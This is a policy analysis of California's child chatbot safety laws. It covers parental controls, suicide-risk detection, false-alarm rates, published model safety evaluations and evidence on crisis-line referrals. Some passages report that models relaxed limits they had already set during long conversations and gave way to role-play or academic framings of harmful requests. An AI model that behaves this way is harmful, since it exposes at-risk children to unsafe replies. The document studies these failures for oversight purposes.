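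Standing instructions are directions that a child gives once and the chatbot keeps following, such as to be blunter or to speak as a particular character. The 17 August draft prohibited children from giving them without a parent's permission. Legislators removed this fifth lock on 28 August. The same day, they excluded information that enables "user preferences" from the definition of memory, so a company can probably let a child's instructions carry over between conversations even while memory is off. The company cannot use the instructions to excuse behaviour it must prevent, but they can otherwise change much of how the chatbot talks to the child.

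SB 1119 does not expressly stop a company from letting a child remove the link between the child's and parent's accounts, or require the company to tell the parent afterwards. This is the most serious omission, because the parent's other powers depend on the link. Once the link is gone, the parent can no longer adjust the defaults or block access, and the company has no linked parent to notify if the child is about to attempt suicide.

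The risk assessment is the best basis for arguing that a company must sometimes give notice anyway. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it identifies. If it finds that children are in more danger after unlinking a parent's account, an automatic message to the parent would be a cheap and obvious measure. But the company writes the assessment itself and could choose a different measure, such as requiring the parent's approval before a child can unlink the account, which would be better than a notice.

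### Other limits on how a company designs its controls

Several other duties make it harder for a company to help children get round the controls, though none of them expressly requires a notice.

A company must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from "encouraging or instructing" a child to circumvent parental controls or conceal their use of the chatbot. Legislators introduced this rule on 17 August, in the same amendments that removed the notice clause. The August version used the broader word "helping". Suppose a boy asks the chatbot to write a message in his father's name asking the company to raise the time limit. The chatbot would clearly be helping him by writing it, but the company could argue that the chatbot was neither encouraging nor instructing him. A court might reject such a fine distinction, but the earlier wording would have avoided the argument.

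It is also unclear whether using an ordinary menu option counts as circumvention. If the product is designed to let a child remove the parent's account, a chatbot that explains where to find the button may only be describing how the product works. A company would be wise to have the chatbot suggest that the child talk to the parent instead.

Section 21813 prohibits "dark patterns" in the design of the safety features and controls. The law defines a dark pattern as a design choice that substantially subverts or impairs "user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Repeated pop-ups urging a child to remove a parent's account would probably qualify, as would a parental control page that made it easy to loosen a limit but very difficult to restore it. A plain button for removing the link is harder to challenge, because it gives the child more choice. The parent could argue that they are also a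 user and that the button defeats their decision to supervise the child.

That argument would have been easier to make under the drafts from March to June, which prohibited design likely to interfere with a reasonable parent's ability to "maintain" a safety feature or parental control. A button that lets a child silently undo the parent's choice fits that description. Legislators replaced this wording with the dark pattern rule on 17 August. The amendments removed both the notice requirement and the design rule that could best have substituted for it.

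Companies must also "actively promote" parental controls through reasonable methods, including reminders, updates and tutorials. This could partly replace the missing notice. For example, a monthly reminder that lists the current settings would show parents a change within a month. But the text requires only that the communications aim to make parents aware of the controls and inform their use, so a generic email with a link to a help page may be enough. The company may also be unable to contact a parent who never linked an account, or one whose child has removed the link.

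The interface must let children and parents reasonably find, understand and use the protections. The company must test this with representative samples of both groups every two years, starting by the beginning of 2028, and document its design decisions. Drafts up to June required annual tests. The tests must check that safety features are "discoverable and usable", which does not clearly include whether a parent would notice that a child had turned one off. A company could easily add that question to the test.

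### A 15-year-old who wants more time

Suppose a 15-year-old has a linked account, and her mother has kept the default settings. When she reaches the two-hour limit, she tries to raise it to three. The company must refuse, because only a parent can change the limit. It does not have to tell her mother that she tried. The deleted clause would not have required this either, since it covered only successful changes. The company may offer a button that sends her mother a request for more time, but the law does not require one.

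She then asks the chatbot how to get around the limit, perhaps the next day, when she can use it again. The company must have taken reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from giving her instructions. If the chatbot answers anyway, the company has not necessarily broken the law, because its duty is only to take reasonable measures.

Next she opens the account settings and removes her mother's account. The text does not specify whether the company may allow this. If the company does allow it, it need not tell her mother or wait for her mother's approval. Under the deleted clause, the company would probably have had to notify her mother promptly, because the link was a parental control that her mother had enabled. The company might have objected that the clause protected only a parent "connected to" the account and that her mother no longer was, but this objection would have been weak because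 her mother was connected when the girl made the change.

Removing the link does not give her more time. The two-hour limit still applies, and nobody can raise it until she links a parent's account again. A child whose parent has left the defaults alone therefore has little to gain from removing the link, at least in terms of time.

The result could be different if her mother had reduced the limit to 30 minutes. Without a linked account, "the default settings shall not be changed", but the text does not cover changes a parent made earlier. If the company restores the defaults, the girl gains an hour and a half a day by removing the link. If her mother had blocked access altogether, the girl might regain access to the chatbot. Her mother could argue that the company has in effect let a child change a parent-only setting, which the law forbids. The company could reply that it has only restored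 the default the law prescribes. The mother's argument seems stronger to me, because the other reading would let a child cancel almost any restriction a parent had added.

If her mother had instead raised the limit to four hours, leaving it there after the link ends would give a child with no linked parent twice the default. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that such a child stays on the defaults. The safest design is to keep any block in place and apply the stricter of the parent's limit and the default. Requiring a parent's approval to end the link would be simpler still, unless the child may be in danger from that parent.

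## How does a chatbot detect that a child is at risk, and how often is it wrong?

The chatbot may detect that a child is in danger while it writes a reply, or separate software may flag the conversation for the company. At OpenAI, trained staff then read flagged conversations before anyone alerts a parent. OpenAI says the system raises some false alarms, but its public descriptions don't give a rate. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones, because few users talk about suicide in any given week.

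### From a message to an alert

The first safeguard is the chatbot's own reply. Companies train its model to recognise distress and suggest contacting a crisis line or a trusted person. This reply can provide the referral that Adam's Law requires, but it does not alert anyone at the company to the child's distress.

In September 2025, OpenAI also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

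The next step is usually a classifier, software that estimates how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category such as "suicidal intent". The company chooses a cut-off, and the software flags anything that scores above it. A lower cut-off catches more children in danger but also flags more who are safe. A classifier can score single messages or whole conversations. Often only the surrounding messages show whether "I can't do this any more" is about algebra homework or suicide.

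The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) quotes OpenAI's content moderation policy, which lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among the company's tools. Hash-matching compares files with known material, and blocklists search for set terms, so neither is much use when a child describes a suicidal thought in their own words. The bill AB 1988, which would have paused some chats for human review, called for "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone", but Adam's Law has no such rule.

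If the software detects potential harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the teenager's case, according to OpenAI's announcement of parental controls, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). If the reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the linked parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes these notices as rare.

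OpenAI has described the timing in more detail for adults, who can name a friend or relative for the company to alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the process has four steps:

1. Software detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
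3. Trained staff review the case, with a target of under one hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message that gives the general reason but no chat details.

The feature builds on the alerts for parents, so the process for teenagers is probably similar, but it is unclear whether the one-hour target applies to them. An hour is fast for human review but slow if a child intends to act within minutes. The second step partly makes up for this by prompting the user to seek help before any human review.

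OpenAI has been more cautious about calling the authorities. In August 2025, its *Helping people when they need it most* said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, the company was working out when to contact emergency services, for instance if it detected an imminent threat to a teenager's life and could not reach a parent.

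### How common these conversations are

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that the first figure meant about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

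OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported an increase in weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new rate. At the old rate, 900 million users would include about 1.35 million such people.

OpenAI did not break the estimate down by age. The rate among teenagers could be much higher or lower than the rate among all users, and children who use an app sold as a virtual friend may differ from those who use ChatGPT for homework. Once companies determine users' ages under Adam's Law, they could calculate a rate for children, but the law does not require them to publish it.

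The 0.15% figure is also uncertain for adults. It leaves out people who only hint at suicide, and it may include some who are not in danger. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the result. For example, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of safe users would produce more than six false alarms for every person counted in the 0.15%. OpenAI must therefore have used a more accurate method or corrected for false alarms, but it does not say which.

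### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision and recall describe a detection system's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous conversations that the system flags. OpenAI acknowledges that to get useful recall, it must accept some false positives, which are conversations flagged when the user is not at risk. It compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

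These numbers are illustrative, and the error rates are not any company's. Suppose a million children use a chatbot in one week, 0.15% of them (1,500) are at risk, and the system catches 90% of those at risk. The table shows the results if it wrongly flags 1% or 0.1% of the other 998,500 children.

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False alerts | 9,985 | About 1,000 |
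| Children at risk whom the system misses | 150 | 150 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 12% | About 57% |

A system that wrongly flags 1% of safe children is therefore wrong in most of its alerts. For 90% of its alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one safe child in 6,700.

These rates are per child per week, which is a demanding standard for a system that scores each message separately. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 1% of the safe children who send 100 messages a week. A company could therefore truthfully advertise 99.99% accuracy per message and still produce the results in the first column of the table.

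Human review can remove many false alarms. Suppose reviewers read all 11,335 flagged conversations in the first column, confirm 95% of the real cases and dismiss 95% of the false ones. The company would then send about 1,780 alerts, of which 72% would be right. But the reviewers would dismiss the cases of about 68 children at risk, raising the number missed from 150 to 218. At ten minutes a conversation, the work would take about 47 full-time reviewers for every million children, and they would have to cover nights and weekends. A large company can afford these reviewers much more easily than a small one.

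### What this means for an imminent threat

The "credible and imminent" threshold makes false alarms harder to avoid, because fewer children are about to act than show signs of planning or intent. If one in ten of the 1,500 children is about to act, the system must find 150. Even if it wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, it will produce 135 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so again only 12% of the alerts will be correct.

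Even this is optimistic, because the system would probably make more mistakes about the 1,350 children who have suicidal thoughts or plans but are not about to act. Their messages may look almost the same as those of children who are about to act. But these mistakes are less serious than mistakes about a child who was quoting a song, because the 1,350 children still need help.

Alerts that are right only 12% of the time are still useful. In the first column of the table, a flagged child is about 80 times as likely to be at risk as the average child. That is ample reason to show a crisis line, since a child who doesn't need it can ignore it, but a much weaker reason to tell a parent that their child may be about to die. A sensible company would show the crisis line as soon as the software flags a conversation, and have a person check the alert before contacting a parent.

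False alarms therefore give companies another reason to prefer the crisis-line option. Parental notice needs either much better software or a team of reviewers. A company that lacks both but wants to avoid false alarms could set its cut-off so high that it almost never notifies a parent.

### How well chatbots reply

Companies publish more about how their chatbots reply to messages about suicide or self-harm than about the classifiers that flag those conversations. To test the replies, a person or another AI model grades them. A good grade does not show that the company would have flagged the conversation, because a chatbot can give a child the right crisis line number without anyone at the company knowing.

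Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, reports such tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1. In one setting, the model replied harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that posed a potential risk and refused none of the harmless questions on the same subjects. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot service, it replied harmlessly to all of the potentially risky messages and refused 0.45% of the harmless questions.

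The scores were lower for whole conversations. Anthropic's policy experts described simulated users, including their aims and tactics, and another Claude model played each user. A conversation passed only if Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout. The table gives the pass rates for Fable 5.1 and four earlier models, with Anthropic's margins of error.

| Claude model | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
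|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not offered there |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |

The margins are too wide to rank the models, but the difference between the two columns is clear. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user writes anything. Anthropic's system prompt for claude.ai includes safety rules. Anthropic also relied on these instructions for the previous generation of models. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the models had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt largely fixed this.

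This matters for Adam's Law because many companies build chatbots on another company's model. Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults, so the right-hand column does not describe any service for children. A company that builds a companion app for teenagers on the same model starts nearer the left-hand column and must add its own instructions and safeguards. Anthropic requires customers that serve minors to adopt additional safeguards. Under Adam's Law, the company that offers the app is responsible for the crisis protocol, even if another company supplies the model.

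Anthropic ran these tests without the monitoring it adds in actual use, so both columns may understate how safe its products are. The tests also don't measure whether that monitoring works.

OpenAI's most detailed figures date from October 2025, when it reported that an updated GPT-5 followed its guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. The company also estimated that undesirable replies had become 65% less common in real use. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to all of ChatGPT's conversations about suicide.

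In its safety evaluations of the same update, OpenAI used AI models to check whether replies broke its policies. This is practical to repeat for every new model, but an AI grader may miss the same problems as the chatbot. Human grading is also imperfect. The clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time, while two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree about half the time. A score of 91% therefore measures how closely the chatbot follows OpenAI's idea of a good answer, which some clinicians would dispute.

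### Long conversations, hints and fiction

Conversations between a child and a companion chatbot can last for months, so tests of whole conversations are more relevant than tests of single messages. Chatbots do worse on whole conversations partly because mistakes accumulate. If a chatbot handles 99.3% of risky messages well and its mistakes are independent, it will get through 20 of them without a mistake only 87% of the time. A conversation can also change how the model behaves. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. They observed this across several kinds of harmful request, not just those about suicide.

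Anthropic has also tested whether its models can recover when given real conversations that had already started to go wrong. In its tests of simulated conversations at that time, three earlier Claude models scored 86%, 78% and 56%, again without a system prompt. Two of those scores are higher than any in the left-hand column above, but Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so this does not prove that newer models are worse.

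In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, on cases it selected because they were likely to cause failures. Its February 2026 update mentions new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The two companies' results are hard to compare because each company wrote its own cases and its own definition of a good reply.

The one-hour session limit in Adam's Law may help by keeping conversations short. However, a company may let children aged 16 or older return to a stored conversation, and if the model then processes the whole exchange again, the break has not shortened it.

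Hints are harder to detect than plain statements. A child may give away a favourite possession or ask who would look after the dog, without ever mentioning death. To recognise such hints, the classifier needs context, perhaps from several days of conversation. The safety exception to the ban on conversational memory should allow it to use that context. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk is evident from the broader context rather than from an explicit request.

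A girl who writes a story about a suicidal narrator may be describing herself, or she may only be writing a story. A company that flags every dark story will bother many young writers, but one that ignores fiction can miss a child in danger. Fable 5.1's reviewers found it somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate, such as academic and historical exercises about violent extremism. They had seen a similar weakness to role-play in Opus 5. OpenAI says it does not intend to include fictional writing or gaming in its alerts about violence, which are a separate kind of parental notice. Excluding them as firmly from suicide alerts would be risky.

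None of the scores above come from tests with simulated teenagers. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18, but those limits cover much more than suicide. A good test for Adam's Law would simulate children of different ages, with their slang, their school problems and their reasons for hiding things from parents. The law's risk assessment must cover child users specifically, so a company that relied only on tests with adult characters would struggle to defend its assessment.

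### What companies must measure and report

Companies will have to report some figures under SB 243, whose text is in LegiScan's *SB 243* (2025). From 1 July 2027, an operator must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with three items:

- how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users
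- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions

The office must publish data from the reports on its website. The first reports should cover 2026, before Adam's Law's own crisis protocol begins.

A count of referrals does not show how accurately a company detects risk. The count may rise because more users are in distress, because the service has grown, or because the company lowered its cut-off for making a referral. A company that shows a crisis line after every mention of sadness would report more referrals than a careful competitor. Ten referrals could come from ten users or from one user on ten occasions.

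Under SB 243, the report may include "only the information listed", which leaves out the number of users, their ages, false alarms and missed cases. A company can publish these figures elsewhere, but the official figures will be hard to compare without them.

Some companies may argue that they don't have to file a report at all. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1988, SB 243 covers only platforms that offer several companion chatbots, because it defines a platform as one that lets a user engage with "companion chatbots", in the plural. On that reading, a company with a single chatbot would have duties under Adam's Law but not SB 243. But California's codes generally treat the plural as including the singular, so a company would be unwise to rely on this argument.

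SB 243 separately requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It does not define these methods or specify how operators must use the results. Clinicians usually measure suicidal thoughts with tested questionnaires that ask about them directly, whereas a classifier infers them from whatever a user writes. An operator could best justify calling a classifier evidence-based with a study that compared its flags with clinicians' judgements of the same conversations. A company with only a keyword list and no such study would have a weak case.

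A chatbot could also ask users directly whether they are having suicidal thoughts. Anthropic considers it an improvement that Fable 5.1 does this more often. Adam's Law prohibits most chatbots from trying to diagnose a child's mental health, but asking a question to help decide whether to show a crisis line is not obviously a diagnosis, though a long questionnaire that ended in a risk score would be closer to one.

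### Does the law reward weak detection?

The stronger duty under Adam's Law depends on what an operator "determines", so a company that detects little will send few notices and preserve few conversations. It may also have less evidence against it in court. The Raines' case relies partly on flags that OpenAI's systems allegedly raised, and a company whose systems raised none could not face that particular accusation.

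SB 243's duty to refer users to a crisis service is the best protection against this, because it applies whenever a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, regardless of what the company determines. If a child writes plainly that she wants to die and the chatbot replies with film recommendations, the company has probably broken SB 243, however bad its classifier is. But this protection covers only the referral, not the stronger duty.

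The option to use a crisis line also gives companies less incentive to overlook threats. A company that responds to every imminent threat with a button for 988 spends almost nothing on each additional case, so it saves little by detecting fewer. A company that has chosen to notify parents saves more, because each case takes staff time, may anger a family and adds records to keep.

The chaptered text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, includes several other duties that make it harder for a company to keep a weak detection system. In its risk assessment, the company must summarise its evaluations of each covered harm, describe its methods, and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must also mitigate the risks it identifies, so a company that found its classifier missed half of the suicidal children in a test could hardly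 leave the classifier unchanged.

The company must also let outsiders report incidents directly to it, so a parent or teacher can tell it about a child its system missed. After a few such reports, the company would struggle to claim it didn't know its detection was poor.

Independent auditors will later examine the safeguards, and their reports must describe tests of how well a company's measures work. But auditors will find missed cases hard to count. In the first column of the earlier illustration, only about one unflagged child in 6,600 was at risk, so an auditor who read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged children would expect to find one or two. It would be more efficient to read conversations that scored just below the cut-off, or to run simulated conversations with a known level of risk through the live system and count the flags. The law requires neither method.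 The smaller companies that are exempt from audits until 2032 are also the least likely to have a team of reviewers.

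## Does referring a young person to a crisis line help?

A referral to a crisis line probably helps some young people, but many who see one never make contact. Those who do usually feel less distressed by the end of the call or chat. It is harder to show that contact prevents deaths, although suicides among young Americans have fallen below projections since the 988 line opened in July 2022. No chatbot company seems to have published how often its users follow a referral, so the best evidence on this comes from other apps and websites.

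### How many people follow a referral

A chatbot does not always show a referral when it should. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct high-risk users to 988, but the tool failed to do so in some high-risk cases that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested, according to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) is the most encouraging trial of what happens after a referral. It studied Koko, an anonymous app whose users help each other with stressful situations. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and all of them saw a list of crisis services. The app randomly chose about half of them and also asked how likely they were to use the list. Anyone who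 did not answer "very likely" could pick from five common doubts and read a short reply. For example, users who feared a visit from the police read that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

Only 41% of participants answered a follow-up several hours later. Among them, 48.9% of the prompted group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the other group. If nobody who skipped the follow-up had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. Either way, the prompt raised use by at least a fifth, but most people in both groups did not report using a service.

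The trial relied on self-reported behavior, and one of its authors co-founded Koko. It did not record ages, though a separate survey of Koko users found an average age of 18. Among people who told the app it was wrong to think they were in crisis and who answered the follow-up, 41% said they had used a crisis service anyway, which supports showing referrals generously.

A Dutch trial of a similar prompt found no such benefit. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited visitors to the national helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little interest in making contact. Participants had to be at least 16, and about half of those who finished were under 25. They all chose a reason for their reluctance, then read either a message tailored to that reason or standard advice. A button for the helpline was pressed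 by 33.1% of those given the tailored message and 35.7% of those given standard advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two results may be compatible. Koko asked only the prompted group about its doubts, whereas the Dutch website asked everyone. If the question itself makes people reconsider, the Dutch trial could not have detected that effect. But the Dutch researchers recorded what people pressed instead of asking them later, so their result is a better guide to how a button would perform.

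The Dutch trial also suggests that layout matters. A plain choice between two buttons may lead more people to a helpline than a well-written paragraph does. Both groups finished on a screen with one button for the helpline and one to exit, and about a third chose the helpline. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the website's self-test visit the page about contacting the helpline. The comparison is rough because people who complete a trial are probably more willing than average.

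The least encouraging study is *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, by Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024). They followed 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks and sent an automated prompt whenever someone reported more than minimal suicidal intent. They sent it 221 times, and people usually opened it, but at the follow-up an hour later, nobody reported having used a crisis service. An hour is short, and many participants already distrusted crisis lines. The 25 who had called one before rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average.

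Children who use companion chatbots probably resemble Koko's young users more than they resemble these adults, who were 35 on average and were paid to answer surveys. But the adults saw the prompt repeatedly, as a child who talks to a chatbot for months would. People may soon start scrolling past a banner that appears after every sad message.

A company could easily count how many children press its crisis button without learning what they tell a counsellor. SB 243's annual reports will not include this number, because they count only referrals.

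### What puts people off

In the Koko trial, people who were reluctant to use a crisis service gave these reasons most often, and could give more than one:

- they just wanted to chat (53%)
- they did not want anyone to call the police (43%)
- their thoughts felt too intense (31%)
- they did not trust professionals (20%)
- they had no phone (14%)

In the Dutch trial, the most common reason was that people did not think their problems were serious enough. About one in nine feared that others would find out, which may especially worry teenagers who share a bedroom or a phone plan.

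A chatbot can answer some of these doubts truthfully. A child does not need to be about to die to contact 988, and counsellors rarely send emergency services against a caller's wishes. The chatbot should say "rarely" and not "never", because a child who feels deceived may not ask for help again. Fear of forced hospitalisation is also common among adults, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*. In a survey described in the same article, far more adults under 50 named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support. These people may hear about 988 only from a chatbot.

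Some teenagers would rather talk to someone their own age. At Oregon's YouthLine, trained teenage volunteers answer calls, texts and chats. Adam's Law accepts an "equivalent" helpline in place of 988, so a company could offer a youth service too, if it is open when the child needs it.

In July 2025 the federal government closed 988's specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people, who had made up about a tenth of 988's contacts. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that his department was working to restore it (Shastri, 2026, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, Associated Press).

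### What "streamlined access" could look like

Adam's Law does not define the "streamlined access" to a crisis line that it accepts in place of notifying a parent. The term could describe at least three designs:

- **A phone number.** The chatbot prints "988" and the child leaves the app to call or text it.
- **A button.** One tap opens a call, a text message or the helpline's web chat, and the child then has to speak or press send.
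- **A live transfer.** A counsellor joins the conversation, or a chat with one opens in the same window.

A printed number is the weakest reading of the law, because the ordinary referral already provides one. A button fits the wording well, since a company may give access through the child's device. A live transfer would suit the many people who "just want to chat", but it would need an agreement with a helpline and enough counsellors to take the transfers. The company would also have to decide whether the counsellor sees the earlier conversation. Sharing it could spare the child from repeating painful details, but the child should be able to refuse.

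None of these trials compares the three designs, but two of them suggest that text should come first. When the adults in Coppersmith and colleagues' study chose between calling a service and texting one, they chose text 81 times and calls 19 times. Koko's users were about three times as likely to report using a crisis text line as a suicide hotline. A single "Call 988" button would therefore be a poor design for teenagers, and a teenager on a laptop with no phone couldn't use it at all. OpenAI's help page *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* describes helplines that offer phone, text or chat. A company should show all the available options on the same screen.

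### Does contact reduce the risk?

People who reach a crisis line usually feel better by the end of the conversation. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of telephone lines and seven of text-based services. Distress or suicidal thoughts fell in nearly all the studies that measured them. The exception was a Dutch online peer-support forum, where 12% of users felt worse afterwards. In the largest study of an American crisis chat service, two-thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful and 45% said they were less suicidal at the end.

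These studies provide little evidence about how people fare in the weeks after a conversation. Most compare the same people before and after the conversation, with no group that went without help. People tend to call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. Surveys after a chat also miss those who left angry or disappointed. The review covered only adults, so it is weaker evidence for a 14-year-old.

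A crisis line can also lead callers to longer-term care. In one American study in the review, 44% of the suicidal or distressed callers whom counsellors referred to mental health care went on to use it. Cost or their own attitudes to treatment often stopped the others.

The best evidence on deaths comes from a research letter by Patel, Liu and Jena in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes the method. The researchers used a model based on trends and seasonal patterns in national death records since January 1999 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024 without the 988 line. They projected 39,901 deaths, but 35,529 occurred, 4,372 fewer.

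| Group | Suicide deaths compared with projection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | 11.0% lower | 8.7% to 13.1% |
| Same ages, ten states where answered calls rose most (146%) | 18.2% lower | 15.2% to 21.1% |
| Same ages, ten states where answered calls rose least (24%) | 10.6% lower | 7.9% to 13.2% |
| Ages 65 and over, whole country | 4.5% lower | 1.8% to 7.1% |

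Several checks support a link with 988. Deaths fell most where calls rose most, and they fell less among older people, who use the line less. There was no similar fall among young people in England, which had no comparable change to its crisis lines. The result also held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the model.

But a projection cannot show what would have happened without 988. The suicide rate in this age group rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, then fell to about 15, according to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026). The estimate of lives saved depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. If the rise was about to end for some other reason, the estimate would include lives that 988 did not save. The confidence intervals do not account for this possibility, because they measure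 only the uncertainty within the model.

In the states with the smallest increases in calls, where calls rose by only a quarter, deaths were still 10.6% below projection, almost the same as the national figure. Something other than extra calls therefore probably explains much of the national fall. The gap between the two groups of states, 7.6 percentage points, is a better guide to how far greater use of 988 may have reduced deaths. Even that could be too high, because states that promoted the line may also have spent more on other kinds of suicide prevention, as the mental health policy researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer told Scientific American.

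The choice of age group also calls for some caution. Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight across all ages, and that the larger fall appeared when the team broke down the data. Looking at many groups raises the chance of finding a striking result in one of them. However, young adults use the line most, so one would expect to see an effect among them.

The size of the effect is at least plausible. People had contacted the 988 line 17.7 million times by about mid-2025, according to *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*. To account for all 4,372 fewer deaths, the line would have had to prevent roughly one death for every few thousand contacts.

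I think 988 has probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than the headline figure. But the study doesn't show that a chatbot's referral saves lives, because it evaluated a short national number together with about $1.5 billion for call centres and staff. It also covered few people who count as children under Adam's Law, since only those aged 15 to 17 are under 18. Press reports can obscure this; the Associated Press, for example, gave the age range as 15 to 23.

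Holding crisis lines to a much higher standard of proof than treatment would be unfair. In the recent large randomised trials covered by the review *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, no treatment for young people reduced suicidal thoughts or attempts. A referral also takes very little effort, so it is worth making even if it helps only a small share of those who see it.

### Can 988 answer everyone?

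Between July 2022 and September 2025, calls to the 988 crisis line rose by about 87%, texts by 260% and chats by 23%, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The share of calls that counsellors answered rose, but the shares for texts and chats fluctuated, as did waiting times. Text and chat, which young people seem to prefer, have therefore been less dependable than calls. The federal agency that runs 988 set local centres a goal of answering more than 90% of texts and chats by September 2026.

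Funding is also uncertain. The federal budget request for 2027 would keep it at $534.6 million for an expected 11 million contacts. According to AJMC's report on the *JAMA* paper, funding falls short of demand in nearly half the states, and most states have no permanent source of money for their centres.

More effective chatbot referrals could lengthen waits at 988 unless it adds counsellors. An estimated 1.35 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If a fifth of them are in the United States, and a tenth of those contact 988 because of a referral, it would receive 27,000 more contacts a week, about 13% above the expected number. Both shares are guesses, and children would account for only part of the total.

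A company should therefore test what happens after a child taps through to a crisis line, including late at night. If the child has to wait for a counsellor, the screen should show another way to get help instead of returning to the ordinary chat.

### AB 1988 and Oregon's law

AB 1988, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, would have required more than a referral. After a user's first message credibly expressing an intent or desire to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have had to acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek human support, and give options to call, text or chat with 988. A second such message within 72 hours would have triggered a pause, for adults as well as children, and the company could not have described the pause as a punishment.

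The bill originally set a pause of 20 minutes. Amendments on 14 April replaced this with human review but set no deadline for it, so a pause could have lasted all night. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences asked Pellerin's office about the missing deadline, the evidence for choosing 72 hours, and the training reviewers would need. Its policy committee still recommended supporting the bill. The only opponent listed in April, a cable and broadband trade group, objected to the definition of a companion chatbot, not to the pause.

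AB 1988 passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate. All three committee hearings set for June were cancelled at Pellerin's request, the last on 26 June, according to GovBuddy's page on the bill. The legislative session has since ended, so the bill has almost certainly died.

Oregon's SB 1546 is closer in design to California's existing law. It requires AI companion platforms to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and immediately connect users to 988 or a similar service. It also adds protections for minors and requires companies to report referral data to the state's health authority, according to Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026). Lines for Life, which runs YouthLine and campaigned for the law, does not mention a pause in its summary.

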